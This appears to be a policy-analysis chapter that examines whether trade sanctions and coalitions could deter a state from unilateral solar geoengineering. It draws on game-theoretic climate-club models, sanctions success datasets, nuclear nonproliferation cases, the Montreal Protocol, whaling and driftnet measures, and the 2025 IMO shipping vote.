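Suppose ten equal states trade with Southland, and it will return to the cap if at least eight of them close their markets. Southland's return is worth $3 billion a year to each state, and closing its market costs each state $2 billion a year. If exactly eight take part, none wants to leave, because it would save $2 billion and lose $3 billion. If all ten take part, any one can leave and save $2 billion, because the other nine are enough to keep Southland at the cap. If none has closed its market, none wants to go first, because acting alone would cost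 it $2 billion and would not bring Southland back to the cap.

A group of eight is therefore possible but fragile. If each member thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the sanctions would fail without it, it expects to lose $1.5 billion by leaving and save $2 billion, so it leaves. If leaving also gave a member cheap goods from Southland worth another $1.5 billion to it, it would leave even if it knew that the sanctions would then fail. The states could at least avoid the problem of going first by agreeing that no one has to act until eight have joined.

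Barrett studied this problem in the 1990s, well before he wrote about geoengineering, in his work on self-enforcing environmental treaties. In the simplest models, only two or three countries stay in the treaty. Each new member leads the group to demand deeper emissions cuts, so a country saves more money by leaving, and it still benefits from the others' cuts. Barrett later reviewed existing treaties and, by Nordhaus's account, found very few that made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those that succeeded included penalties in other areas, such as limits on trade.

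In 1997 Barrett modelled a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders. He found that a credible threat to ban trade may keep every country in the treaty, so the ban never has to be used. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, contains such a threat. But the threat is credible only if the members would rather impose the ban than let an outsider free ride, and a few small countries that cut themselves off from the rest of the world would mainly hurt themselves.

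### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus designed his club so that its members would want to impose the penalty. They agree on a minimum price on each tonne of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

He tested the idea on 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. This table shows the choice facing the United States, in billions of dollars a year, if the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 per cent and the other high-income countries have joined:

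| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Climate benefit minus cost of emissions cuts | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside the coalition if there were no tariffs, but the tariffs make it $44.1 billion better off inside. About 70 per cent of that change comes from the profit it makes by taxing the countries that remain outside, and the other 30 per cent comes from avoiding the tariffs itself.

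In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined the club when the tariff was zero. When he started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and gave them no penalties, the group broke up in every simulation. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. But at $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in. The higher carbon price raised the cost of membership without raising the penalty for staying out, so most countries chose to pay the tariff. That left the club with too few members for its tariff to do much harm.

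These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate.

### When outsiders retaliate

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allowed outsiders to retaliate with whatever trade taxes suited them best. In one of the two trade policies they compared, countries tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, whatever the exporting government does. This achieved only 3.4 per cent of the additional emissions cut that the best worldwide carbon price would bring. Much of the world's carbon comes from things that never cross a border, and a single firm can't lower its tax by cutting its emissions, because the tax is based on its industry's average.

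The other use is a club like Nordhaus's. A core group commits itself to a carbon price and to penalizing outsiders, and other countries then decide whether to join. The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country joined:

| Core group | Carbon price per tonne | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

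The best worldwide carbon price would cut emissions by 41 per cent, so the club achieves between a third and two thirds of that reduction. The same tariffs are far more effective when a government can avoid them by changing its policy.

Hagen and Schneider reached a less hopeful conclusion about small groups. They compared coalitions without sanctions, coalitions that put tariffs on outsiders, and coalitions whose tariffs provoked retaliation. When outsiders retaliated, only coalitions with more than half of world GDP remained stable. Members of a smaller coalition pay for their emissions cuts and also lose exports to most of the world, so they have good reason to leave.

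Yet in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model the EU, with about a quarter of world output, can start a club that everyone eventually joins. This result probably differs from Hagen and Schneider's because the model assumes that the core group stays in while it penalizes most of the world and faces retaliation, which is the stage at which Hagen and Schneider's small coalitions break up. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour did check that the core would end up better off than it is today, and that no other country would want to leave the finished club. But a European government that had to win an election during the early rounds might not wait for the benefits.

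When the EU and the United States form the core of the coalition, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join first. China joins late, and India and Australia join last. If this pattern holds for solar geoengineering, a Western coalition would have the least influence over some of the largest economies outside it.

### From free riders to a free driver

A coalition against unilateral geoengineering has an easier task than a climate club, which has to persuade nearly every country to pay for emissions cuts. The coalition only has to persuade a few potential deployers not to act, which costs them no money, though they give up the cooling. It can also monitor compliance more easily, since aircraft are harder to hide than a weak carbon tax. And it doesn't need every country to join, as long as its members include enough of the deployer's customers.

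However, the coalition's penalty has to be much larger than the club's. When Nordhaus's club imposed no tariffs, staying out was worth $8.2 billion a year to the United States, or about 0.05 per cent of GDP. In the previous section's example, Southland gained 1 per cent of GDP by breaking a cap of 1°C, about twenty times that share. The closest parallel in Nordhaus's results is the club with a $100 carbon price, where most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

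The coalition would also earn less from its tariffs than the club would. The United States was attracted to the club mostly by the profit from taxing many outsiders, but this coalition would have only one country to tax. Retaliation would therefore be closer to a pure cost for each member. The deployer is likely to be a big economy, so it could raise that cost by retaliating in turn.

Some states would also have mixed feelings about the offence, because they may want the cooling. A state that stays out of the sanctions on Southland may get both cheap goods and welcome cooling, whereas no state benefits from a neighbour's refusal to cut its emissions.

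Joining such a coalition would cost a government very little at first, and possibly nothing for decades, so neither its partners nor Southland could tell whether it would carry out its threat to sanction a future deployer. Members of a climate club, by contrast, show that they are serious by paying a carbon price from the start.

Northland could copy the club more closely by also putting tariffs on any state that kept trading with Southland. Midland would then lose something if it abandoned the sanctions. But the tariffs would spread the trade war to countries that had released no particles, and they would depend on the same large market as the original sanctions.

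The coalition might do better to offer rewards. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares sanctions on outsiders with benefits for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. Both supported climate coalitions of similar size, but sanctions produced larger emissions cuts, while benefits left the regions better off overall. If the coalition offered Southland something valuable for as long as it respected the cap, Northland would not have to hurt itself to carry out a threat. However, this might also encourage other states to threaten deployment in order to get rewards.

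In their model, coalitions also shrank as the planet warmed, because the gap between how much members and outsiders wanted to emit widened. If the same happened to a coalition against geoengineering, it would be weakest when states were most tempted to deploy.

States that dislike geoengineering can also reduce the reason for it by cutting emissions. In McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023), *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, the amount of geoengineering a country wants is γ(Q° − Q), where Q is the world's emissions cuts, Q° is the level best for the world and γ measures how keen the country is on geoengineering. If Southland's γ is 0.8, each extra unit of cuts by others reduces the geoengineering it wants by 0.8 units. This gives countries that fear overcooling a new reason to join a climate agreement, which McEvoy and colleagues call the anti-driver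 incentive. If this incentive is strong enough, it makes agreements larger and more ambitious. Nobody has to carry out a threat, but the climate responds slowly to emissions cuts, so the cuts would have to begin long before Southland was ready to deploy.

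## How often have sanctions stopped a state from acquiring or using a technology?

In theory, a trade threat works if the target believes it and the threatened loss is large enough. No government has yet made such a threat against a solar geoengineering programme, so the evidence has to come from sanctions over other matters. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from under 5 per cent to 56 per cent, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a sanction or a success.

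### What the datasets count

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott made the first large count of how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, covers 115 cases since 1914. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A complete victory to which sanctions made only a minor contribution scores 4 × 2 = 8, so it doesn't count. They found 40 successes, or about 34 per cent. The 2007 edition, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, draws on 174 case studies.

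Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and nothing else explained it better. He attributed 18 of the other cases to force. Rhodesia's white government, for example, gave way in 1979 after a guerrilla war, 14 years after the sanctions began. He found no real concession in eight cases, classed six as commercial disputes, and judged three unclear. He also removed unsuitable cases from the total, which left five successes out of 85, or 6 per cent.

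Elliott contested this recoding, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His standard is strict, because he gives sanctions no credit when force alone could have produced the result, even if the sanctions had already weakened the government. He also excluded embargoes meant only to deny an adversary particular goods, because these aren't intended to change its decisions. His low success rate therefore measures how often punishment deters or compels, not how often denial works.

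Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. The target gave in at least partly in 27 per cent of cases, and the success rate is 41 per cent if negotiated settlements also count. They could not establish a final outcome for 388 cases, some of them still going on, and without those the two rates rise to 37.5 and 56 per cent. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, in which a government may give way far more easily than it would over a weapon.

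The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth and latest edition has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but does not include threats (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). It records a separate outcome for each aim of a sanction, based on official documents and announcements. A government that wants to drop an expensive policy has a reason to announce that it worked, so these outcomes may overstate how often sanctions succeeded.

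According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, the most common aim of sanctions is to defend human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 per cent of these ended in partial or total success and another 40 per cent are still in force, so about two thirds of the cases that have ended succeeded at least partly.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
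| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1990 edition | 115 | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 85 of the same cases | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, narrow definition | 1,412, including threats | Target gives in partly or fully | 27%, or 37.5% of known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | The same | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |
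| Global Sanctions Data Base, human rights only | 455 | Official sources indicate partial or total success | About 40%, or two thirds of ended cases |

None of these rates is specific to technology. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott grouped nuclear proliferation with human rights under "modest" policy changes, and found that sanctions succeeded in 33 per cent of the cases in that category. But a government that wants a nuclear weapon is unlikely to see giving up that goal as a modest change.

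### The selection effect

When a threat of sanctions works, no sanctions are imposed, so a count of sanctions misses these successes. Suppose 100 governments want a forbidden technology, and others threaten to cut off trade with any that acquires it. Of the 100, 70 value the trade they would lose more than the technology, and the other 30 value the technology more.

If all 100 governments believe the threat, the 70 hold back. The other 30 go ahead, suffer the sanctions and keep the technology. A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would find 30 cases and no successes, although the policy had stopped 70 governments.

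Now suppose that 20 of the 70 think the threat is a bluff. They go ahead too, then give up when the sanctions are imposed. The researcher now finds 20 successes in 50 cases. The measured success rate has risen to 40 per cent because fewer of the 70 believed the threat.

Felbermayr and colleagues point out that failed sanctions can still make later threats more believable. They also suggest that threats have become less effective. Large states once seemed able to get their way with small ones by threat alone, so most sanctions fell on targets of similar size. Since the 1990s, large states have increasingly had to impose sanctions on small ones, perhaps because small states can now find other trading partners more easily.

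The data on threats support a moderate version of the argument. Morgan and colleagues counted 576 successes under their broad definition, 262 at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions had begun. Threats succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, but this figure overstates how often threats work because it leaves out those that failed and led to sanctions. If all 845 cases of imposed sanctions had started with a threat, the success rate would be only 19 per cent. If unknown outcomes count as failures, the real rate must lie between these two figures.

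The remaining 305 threat-only cases include no recorded success, and no sanctions followed. Some outcomes are unknown, but a government looking at this record could reasonably expect that many threats will not be carried out.

Morgan and colleagues excluded standing threats, such as an American law that promises sanctions on any country that explodes a nuclear device. Most countries have no intention of doing so, and counting each of them as a success would make threats look almost infallible. But governments would probably use a standing threat against unilateral geoengineering. To judge whether such a threat works, researchers have to find countries that would have gone ahead without it.

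### Did sanctions prevent nuclear weapons programmes?

Nuclear proliferation is the closest precedent. A single state can build nuclear weapons without its neighbours' consent, and other states that feel endangered have tried both to punish the builder and to withhold the equipment. But the stakes are usually higher than for geoengineering, because governments seek nuclear weapons to protect themselves from attack.

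In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argued that the selection effect hides what American policy achieved. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that, with some exceptions, cut off aid to countries trading in the technology for making bomb material. Governments that depended heavily on the United States now had much to lose, so they stopped starting weapons programmes. The governments that still started programmes were mostly isolated from the United States, and sanctions failed against them.

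The failures alone would be weak support for this argument, so Miller compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had deterred new programmes but had not halted those already under way. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were much more likely to abstain.

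The decline was concentrated among countries that depended on the United States, which fits the threat of American sanctions better than it fits two other changes in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and the countries that sold nuclear equipment tightened their rules. Either change should have affected countries whether or not they depended on the United States.

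Threats also contributed to the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy, Japan and South Korea had delayed ratifying it, but all three ratified it within two years of India's first nuclear test in 1974. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The Smiling Buddha effect*, attributes this to pressure from Canada and the United States in response to the test.

American military protection is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Countries that depend on the United States often host its troops or have its promise to defend them, so they have less need for a bomb. But South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington had withdrawn only some of its troops. The remaining protection was not enough to prevent this, but Washington could threaten to withdraw it too.

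Miller's result is limited as evidence about trade because his measure of dependence covers security as well as economic ties. Losing an American defence commitment might frighten a government far more than losing 2 per cent of its GDP. Reviewing Miller's later book for ISSF, an online forum on international security, Julia MacDonald found his case for the role of sanctions convincing. It is persuasive about sanctions from a country that protects the target, but it is weaker evidence about tariffs from a country that only buys the target's exports.

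### The countries that gave up

South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under Canadian pressure, while hoping to buy a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test. Its weapons programme continued after ratification. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that the government kept negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium from used fuel. American and Canadian objections to the plant held up a sale of Canadian power reactors until 1976. South Korea cancelled the French deal that year and formally suspended the weapons programme in December.

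South Korea is one of Pape's five successes, though he thought the causes "quite unclear" and credited sanctions because there was no firm evidence for another explanation. The recorded economic cost to South Korea was zero. It gave up its programme before its allies had to do much, as a deterrent is supposed to work, although the allies were stopping a programme that already existed.

Taiwan promised the United States in 1976 that it would stop reprocessing, but it continued, so Pape counted the case as a failure. The programme ended only in 1988, after one of its senior scientists defected with evidence and Washington demanded that Taiwan close its research reactor. Miller treats Taiwan as support for his argument. Both judgments are defensible, since the 1976 pressure failed but Taiwan never built a weapon. Pressure worked in 1988 and not in 1976 largely because the United States had by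 then detected that the work was continuing.

### The countries that carried on

Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and India then tested a nuclear device. Pakistan's leaders probably valued a weapon of their own more than any aid the United States could withhold. The American threat to withhold aid was also unreliable. Washington cut off aid in 1979, restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990 after those forces had left. Pakistan tested its own weapons in 1998. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, studied American pressure on Pakistan and three other countries in the 1970s and found a mixed record, partly because Washington kept putting other interests first. He also thought that conditions within the target country mattered more than diplomacy.

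The United Nations imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them for the next 11 years, while North Korea carried out five more tests. The states most willing to punish it had little left to withhold. The United States, for example, had almost no trade with it. China, its main trading partner, disliked the weapons but did not want the government to collapse.

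The evidence from Iran is more mixed. When the United Nations first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in 2006, Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. But sanctions had also cut deeply into its oil income. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for relief, after the United States and its partners dropped their demand that it stop enriching altogether, which suggests that the pressure could enforce what the earlier model calls a cap, but not a ban.

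The cap lasted only as long as the sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A contributor to ISSF's discussion of Miller's book saw the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by the other political party. Iran no longer had any assurance that restraint would be rewarded. It began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

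In June 2025, after almost twenty years of economic pressure on Iran, Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb its enrichment plants. The strikes damaged the plants, and United Nations sanctions came back into force in September. At the start of 2026, inspectors could no longer verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

Libya is another case in which the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of military force. It gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions but also nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. Under Pape's rule about timing, the invasion would probably count as the cause, but Libya had been seeking better relations with the West for years and wanted the remaining sanctions lifted.

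### What did supplier controls achieve?

Governments have also tried to withhold the technology itself. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own laws.

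The Soviet Union responded by copying, stealing and smuggling. In the late 1960s it decided to base its main line of computers on the IBM System/360, released in 1964. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The copies worked, but the Soviet Union stayed years behind the West and had fewer computers. Members of CoCom also broke the rules. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union banned machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, and other governments learned of the sale only years later.

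The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries began meeting in 1975 and agreed to attach conditions to nuclear sales. In 1992, after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons programme built partly with ordinary industrial imports, the group extended its rules to goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

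After Canada withdrew its help, India had to finish a half-built power reactor by itself, which took years longer than planned. It then built more reactors, mostly small, to similar designs. The controls slowed India's nuclear industry and raised its costs, but they also gave India a reason to learn to manufacture the equipment at home.

In 1978 France withdrew from a deal to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan was already pursuing another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It bought many of the parts from European firms, often as components too ordinary to be on a control list. The exporting countries had forced Pakistan to develop its own supply, and this helped to create a new supplier outside their rules, as Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North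 Korea.

Delay can still be valuable if governments use the time. South Korea could not get its French plant quickly, which gave its allies time to threaten other parts of their relationship with it. Controls are also more useful when the technology keeps improving, because a country that copies last decade's machine remains behind. They do much less when an older design is good enough to produce a weapon, as it was for the centrifuges Pakistan used to make a bomb.

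### When is the record best and worst?

Sanctions have worked best when the target cared little about the issue. Of the five cases Pape counted as successes, one concerned six prisoners, another three prisoners, and another the location of an embassy. He suggested in 1997 that an oil boycott might make Libya hand over the two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Scotland. Libya handed them over in 1999 under milder United Nations sanctions, but kept its nuclear programme for another four years.

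Deterring a state from acting has also worked better than compelling it to change course, both in Miller's study and in the Global Sanctions Data Base. In the database, sanctions meant to prevent a war have succeeded more often than sanctions meant to end one.

Friendly countries are easier to coerce than rivals. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, sanctions work less well when both sides expect to clash again, presumably because a concession now would weaken the target in the next dispute. They also report that threats succeed more often when the demand is precise and the expected cost to the target is high.

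That last finding seems to conflict with Pape, who found no significant relationship between the target's economic loss and the success of sanctions. Iraq lost about 48 per cent of its national income in the 1990s and did not give in. The selection effect can reconcile the two results. A government that expects to lose a great deal and is willing to yield does so before losing anything, as South Korea did. The largest losses then appear among governments that would accept almost any loss rather than yield.

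Morgan and colleagues found that, under the narrow definition of success, sanctions worked 51 per cent of the time when several states imposed them and 31 per cent when a single state did. Some of this difference may arise because governments find partners more easily when the demand is reasonable, but having more partners also helps by leaving the target with fewer customers.

Most of the conditions that make sanctions less likely to work applied to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It had already begun the war, regarded its aims as vital, expected a long conflict with the countries punishing it, and had large customers that did not join the sanctions. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with others. China and India bought 26 per cent of Russia's crude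 oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent by early 2023. Trade with China, India and Turkey also became cheaper to conduct, which Yalcin and colleagues think might offset Russia's losses entirely.

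## Have trade measures curbed environmental harm caused by other states?

Trade measures have worked better against environmental harm than against nuclear weapons programs or wars, though rarely without help from subsidies, cheap substitutes or a rule that most states already accepted. Most environmental disputes concern something the offending state values much less, such as a refrigerant or a type of fishing net, and other governments can often ban the product whose manufacture does the damage.

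### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and they do the same damage wherever people release them. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and later to end both. A country that stayed out could have kept using CFCs while others paid to replace them, and factories could have moved there.

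The negotiators included Article 4 to prevent this. Its current text (UNEP, *Article 4*) requires members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. The import ban later covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the world's electronics. They dropped the idea in 1993 because, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), detecting CFC traces would have cost far more than it was worth. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

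The export ban worked by denial, since a country that made no CFCs would run short of them. The import ban was mainly a punishment. A country that exported refrigerators would lose its customers unless it changed the refrigerant.

An invented example shows how this affected the decision to join. Ten equal countries trade refrigerators. Giving up CFCs costs a country 3, and losing trade with any one partner costs it 1. If two others have joined, a country that stays out loses trade with both, which costs it 2. If it joins, it pays 3 to give up CFCs and loses 7 in trade with the seven outsiders, for a total of 10. But if seven others have joined, staying out costs 7 and joining costs 5. Once more than six others have joined, every remaining country does better to join.

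The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of participation getting stuck below what Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call a tipping point. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups did better when linking trade to a public good first required the support of enough players. When any single player could impose the link, groups tried it more often but coordinated less well.

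It is hard to tell how much the ban contributed, because members used several instruments at once. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates when countries ratified the Protocol to estimate whether each ratification hastened or delayed others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members caused others to join, and that the trade restriction was the reason. His model also lets the benefit of membership grow over time, which should separate the effect of cheaper substitutes from the influence of one country on another.

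Countries had different motives. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products took effect. Taiwan could not join because most states do not recognise it, but it followed the limits anyway to protect its exports. China and India had large home markets and held out for money. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The OECD put the fund's budget at $240 million for its first three years, including $80 million for the accession of China and India, and $1.05 billion for the next six.

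Giving up CFCs also cost less than industry had predicted. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty (Dugoua 2021). If giving up CFCs had cost 10 in the example above, the last country would have stayed out even after the other nine had joined. The trade ban probably did lead some exporters to join, but only because they had affordable alternatives to CFCs.

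Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) note in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* that few rigorous studies have tested the effects of the Montreal Protocol itself. They examined later regional trade agreements, 44 of which include clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries more exposed to these agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner, and the clauses offset the increase in chemical use that freer trade would otherwise have caused. The clauses had the same effect whether or not the parties could enforce them, so fear of penalties under the trade agreements is unlikely to explain the result.

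Article 4 is also of little use against a member that cheats. After 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere detected new emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, without other members cutting off trade.

### Driftnets and whaling

The United States has tried to protect marine animals by threatening to close its market. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Commerce Secretary certifies countries whose fishing or whaling undermines an international conservation programme, and the president may then ban imports of their fish. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 left less discretion, requiring the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half once the secretary had certified it for whaling.

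Japan earned much more from fishing in American waters than from whaling. In 1984 it agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and Washington agreed not to certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued to force the certification, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the commerce secretary could decide whether to certify Japan. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988, but it had already begun killing whales under a treaty exception for scientific research. By then Washington had also given all of Japan's fishing quota to American boats. Japan had therefore lost the access it gave up commercial whaling partly to protect, and the United States could no longer use its best threat.

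| Target | Conduct | American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Peru and South Korea, 1978 | Whaling outside the International Whaling Commission | Certification, but no import ban | All three joined the commission by 1979 |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | Exceeding its whaling quota | Cut its fishing quota by half | Ended commercial whaling in 1987 |
| Norway, 1993 | Resuming commercial whaling | Certification, but no import ban | Continued whaling |
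| Taiwan, 1994 | Trade in tiger and rhinoceros parts | Banned imports of its wildlife products | Tightened its laws, and the ban ended in 1995 |
| Iceland, 2004, 2011 and 2014 | Whaling and trade in whale meat | Certification and diplomatic measures | Continued whaling |

The Taiwanese case is the only time a president has used the Pelly Amendment to ban imports, and the ban covered a tiny share of Taiwan's exports. In the early cases, certification alone was often enough to change a government's behavior, presumably because governments still believed that a ban might follow. Norway and Iceland, however, had seen several presidents decline to impose one. Both were also American allies whose whaling industries had strong domestic support, so the US government was reluctant to start a trade dispute and had little reason to expect to win it.

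Trade measures against driftnet fishing were a clearer success. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the North Pacific with nets up to about 50 kilometres long, which also drowned dolphins, turtles and seabirds. Under a 1987 law, the United States threatened to certify countries that refused to let observers monitor the catch, and all three governments accepted monitoring. In December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly called for an end to large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. Congress then passed a law that barred driftnet vessels from American ports, provided for bans on fish from the countries responsible, and let the president extend a Pelly ban to any product. The three fleets stopped using the nets on the high seas by roughly the deadline.

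The General Assembly's resolution makes it hard to credit the trade threat alone. Pacific island states had also been campaigning against the nets, and the governments concerned could move their crews to other kinds of fishing. But the resolution was not binding, and the possible loss of the American market gave governments a practical reason to obey it. Italy had less to fear at first, because the US government did not name Italy as an offender until 1996, when an American court ordered it to. Italy then promised to reduce its driftnet fleet, but some of its boats kept using the nets for years.

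### Modified crops and the European market

A large market can also influence other countries' choice of technology without threatening them. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, and it has since required labels on food made from them. In 2007 South Africa was the only African country growing such crops commercially, and a common explanation was fear of losing European customers. Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002. Its government cited health risks but also worried about farm exports to Europe.

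Trade patterns give this explanation only limited support. African countries grow maize mainly for themselves and their neighbours, and European rules do not require labels on cotton cloth or on meat from animals that ate modified feed. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg's earlier work on trade suggested that few African exports were at risk. In *Starved for Science* (2008), he still argued that European influence had kept the technology out of Africa, but he gave considerable weight to European aid, advice and campaign groups. African governments may also have overestimated the danger to their exports, which would discourage adoption as much as a real danger would.

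Later decisions had other causes as well. Burkina Faso began growing modified cotton in 2008 but abandoned it from 2016, because the fibres were too short and sold for less. Nigeria approved a modified cowpea in 2019 and modified maize in 2024, both of which are mostly eaten within the country.

The fear of losing export markets had a more obvious effect in North America. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat after American and Canadian farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might reject their whole crop. American farmers had kept planting modified maize when European sales collapsed after 1998, because they sold most of it at home. European rules stopped the wheat but not the maize because farmers relied more on exports to sell their wheat.

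### The vote on a carbon price for shipping

A state can also use trade threats to prevent others from adopting an environmental rule. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that it would apply to vessels above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. The charges are expected to raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year, mainly to subsidise cleaner fuel.

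Governments met in October 2025 to vote on adopting the framework. Shortly before the vote, the US secretaries of state and transportation warned that countries supporting it could face tariffs, sanctions, port fees or visa restrictions on their crews. They also threatened sanctions on individual officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year postponement, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

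Adoption would have required a two-thirds majority, but postponement needed only a simple one. If four of the 57 states that voted to postpone had voted the other way, the motion would have failed. Such broad threats very likely changed at least four votes, since only 16 states had voted against the draft in April, but nobody can say with confidence which ones. The oil-producing states opposed the framework in their own interest. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the European Union by abstaining. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some Greek owners had invested heavily in ships powered by natural gas and sided with the framework's opponents. President Trump has since claimed credit for stopping the measure, but a government that made such threats would claim credit whether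 or not they had worked.

Washington asked little of other governments, which could avoid the penalty by abstaining or voting for a delay, without changing any domestic policy. A government that voted for the framework would bear the penalty alone, while the benefit of a carbon price would be spread across the world. The free-rider problem therefore helped the state making the threat.

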